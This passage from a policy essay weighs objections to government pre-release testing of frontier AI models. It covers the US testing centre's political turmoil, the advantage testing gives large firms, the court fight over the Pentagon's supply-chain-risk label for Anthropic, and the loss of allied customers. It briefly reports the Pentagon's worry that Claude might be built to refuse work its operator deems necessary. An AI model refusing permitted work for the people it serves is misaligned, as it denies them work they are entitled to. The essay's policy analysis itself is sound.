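Politics has also disrupted the centre. By July it had lost three directors in about a year, and in November the head of its parent institute was still filling in as director. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Closer ties with the president might bring the centre more money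 and attention, but they might also tempt its staff to soften a finding that embarrasses him or a friendly company.

More money would not immediately solve the scientific problems. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Existing methods may check that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

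The objection correctly describes the government in 2026, but part of the problem would be cheap to fix. Obernolte's $100 million is about 0.005% of the almost $2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in November. Congress would be unwise to require tests before funding them, because every developer would then have to wait for a few overworked people. Protecting the testers from political pressure may be harder than paying them.

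### The advantage to large companies

SAN reports that Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" in July when discussing proposals to restrict Chinese models. He thought the restrictions would mainly help those two companies by eliminating open-source competition. People who distrust testing make the same complaint about it. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves.

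The costs of a review favour large companies. If preparing for one cost a hypothetical $5 million in staff time, lawyers and secure equipment, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Large companies also have people in Washington who know the testers and can explain an awkward result.

A high threshold for testing would exempt most small companies, since few of them build models near the frontier. It would still cover a small laboratory that built one and planned to publish the weights. The government could not reasonably exempt that laboratory, because its release would be the hardest to undo, but it could pay for the test and send its own engineers to help.

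Secrecy makes the imbalance worse. A company that has seen the framework knows how to prepare for a review, while its smaller rivals have to guess. Publishing the framework would remove most of this advantage with almost no downside.

The large companies' motives for wanting testing are hard to judge. OpenAI has asked for a better-funded testing centre, as a responsible developer would, but so would a company that expected review to burden its rivals more. Sacks has a financial interest too, since he has invested in SpaceX, which now owns a competitor of both companies, according to CBS News. The evidence so far shows that small developers were left out of the discussions, but not that any of them lost business as a result.

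### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An administration could use its powers over AI models to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic says this has already happened to it, and one federal judge agrees.

The quarrel began in the winter, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that it normally gives to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government acted under two statutes, which is why two courts have reached opposite results:

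- **Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement law.** In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation broke the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but not to campaign against the company's unrelated business.
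- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.** On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that designation as a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

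Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse expected it to grant the request because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

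The hostility continued on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his reason, that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. It also cites CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks failed. Michael serves on the Super Intelligence Force, where he helps to oversee all the developers, including the one he publicly calls a risk.

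The dispute had nothing to do with a test. The Pentagon could act against Anthropic without any finding about what Claude can do, so refusing to test models would not have protected the company. But a secret test would give a hostile official another way to act against a company. He could announce that its model had exceeded a classified threshold, and the company could not check the claim or compare its result with a rival's. Under any statute that courts read the way the majority read this one, even proof of a bad motive might not help the company.

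A published standard would make favouritism easier to see. If two models both completed an attack six times in ten and only one needed a licence, anyone could ask why. Favouritism is the best-evidenced objection to giving officials more power over models, because a court has found that the abuse occurred. But the objection is to officials' discretion, and they would have less of it than they do now if the test had public criteria, the same tasks for every developer and a right of appeal to a judge.

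### Allies and foreign customers

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June shutdown cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning or any remedy under their contracts. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its defences on an American model must now allow for another shutdown. RANE warns that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

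Allies cannot easily build their own replacements. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a country that can just afford a leading model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to afford one in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

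American companies could lose most if customers switch to open-weight models. A customer who downloads one can keep running it whatever the American or Chinese government decides, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Switching also carries risks, because American officials have discussed restricting Chinese AI companies, and a European business with American customers might have to stop using their models.

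Foreign customers complain about losing access suddenly, and a test before release might make that less likely. A buyer would rather learn in March that a model will never be available than build a product on it and lose it in June. But a favourable result would be worth little unless it brought some security, such as a promise of notice before any later restriction except in an emergency. The government could also exempt close allies, as the AI Diffusion Rule partly did. However, it reportedly wanted its own testers to see new models before Britain's testers did, which suggests that it was moving in the other direction.

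So far the evidence is mainly warnings and cases of companies switching models during the shutdown. It does not show how many of them left for good. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so even a large loss of trust might take a year or two to appear in sales.

### Objections to testing and objections to its design

Few of the eight objections would defeat every form of testing:

| Objection | What it counts against |
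|---|---|
| Delay | Long reviews, and reviews that begin only after the developer's own tests end |
| Growth into a licence | Broad powers without limits in law, with or without a test |
| Free speech | Compulsory approval before anyone can publish weights |
| Theft of weights and secrets | Any test that takes the weights out of the developer's control |
| Lack of staff and money | Any test by the present centre, above all a compulsory one |
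| Advantage to large companies | Secret rules, and compulsory tests at the developer's expense |
| Political abuse | Secret thresholds and discretionary orders |
| Loss of allies and customers | Sudden withdrawal of access |

The objections are harder to answer than they look in the table, because fixing one can make another worse. A 30-day limit with automatic approval prevents long delays, but if the centre had too few testers, dangerous models would get through when the time ran out. Giving the whole job to the NSA would supply the staff, but the NSA publishes little and belongs to the department that is fighting Anthropic in court.
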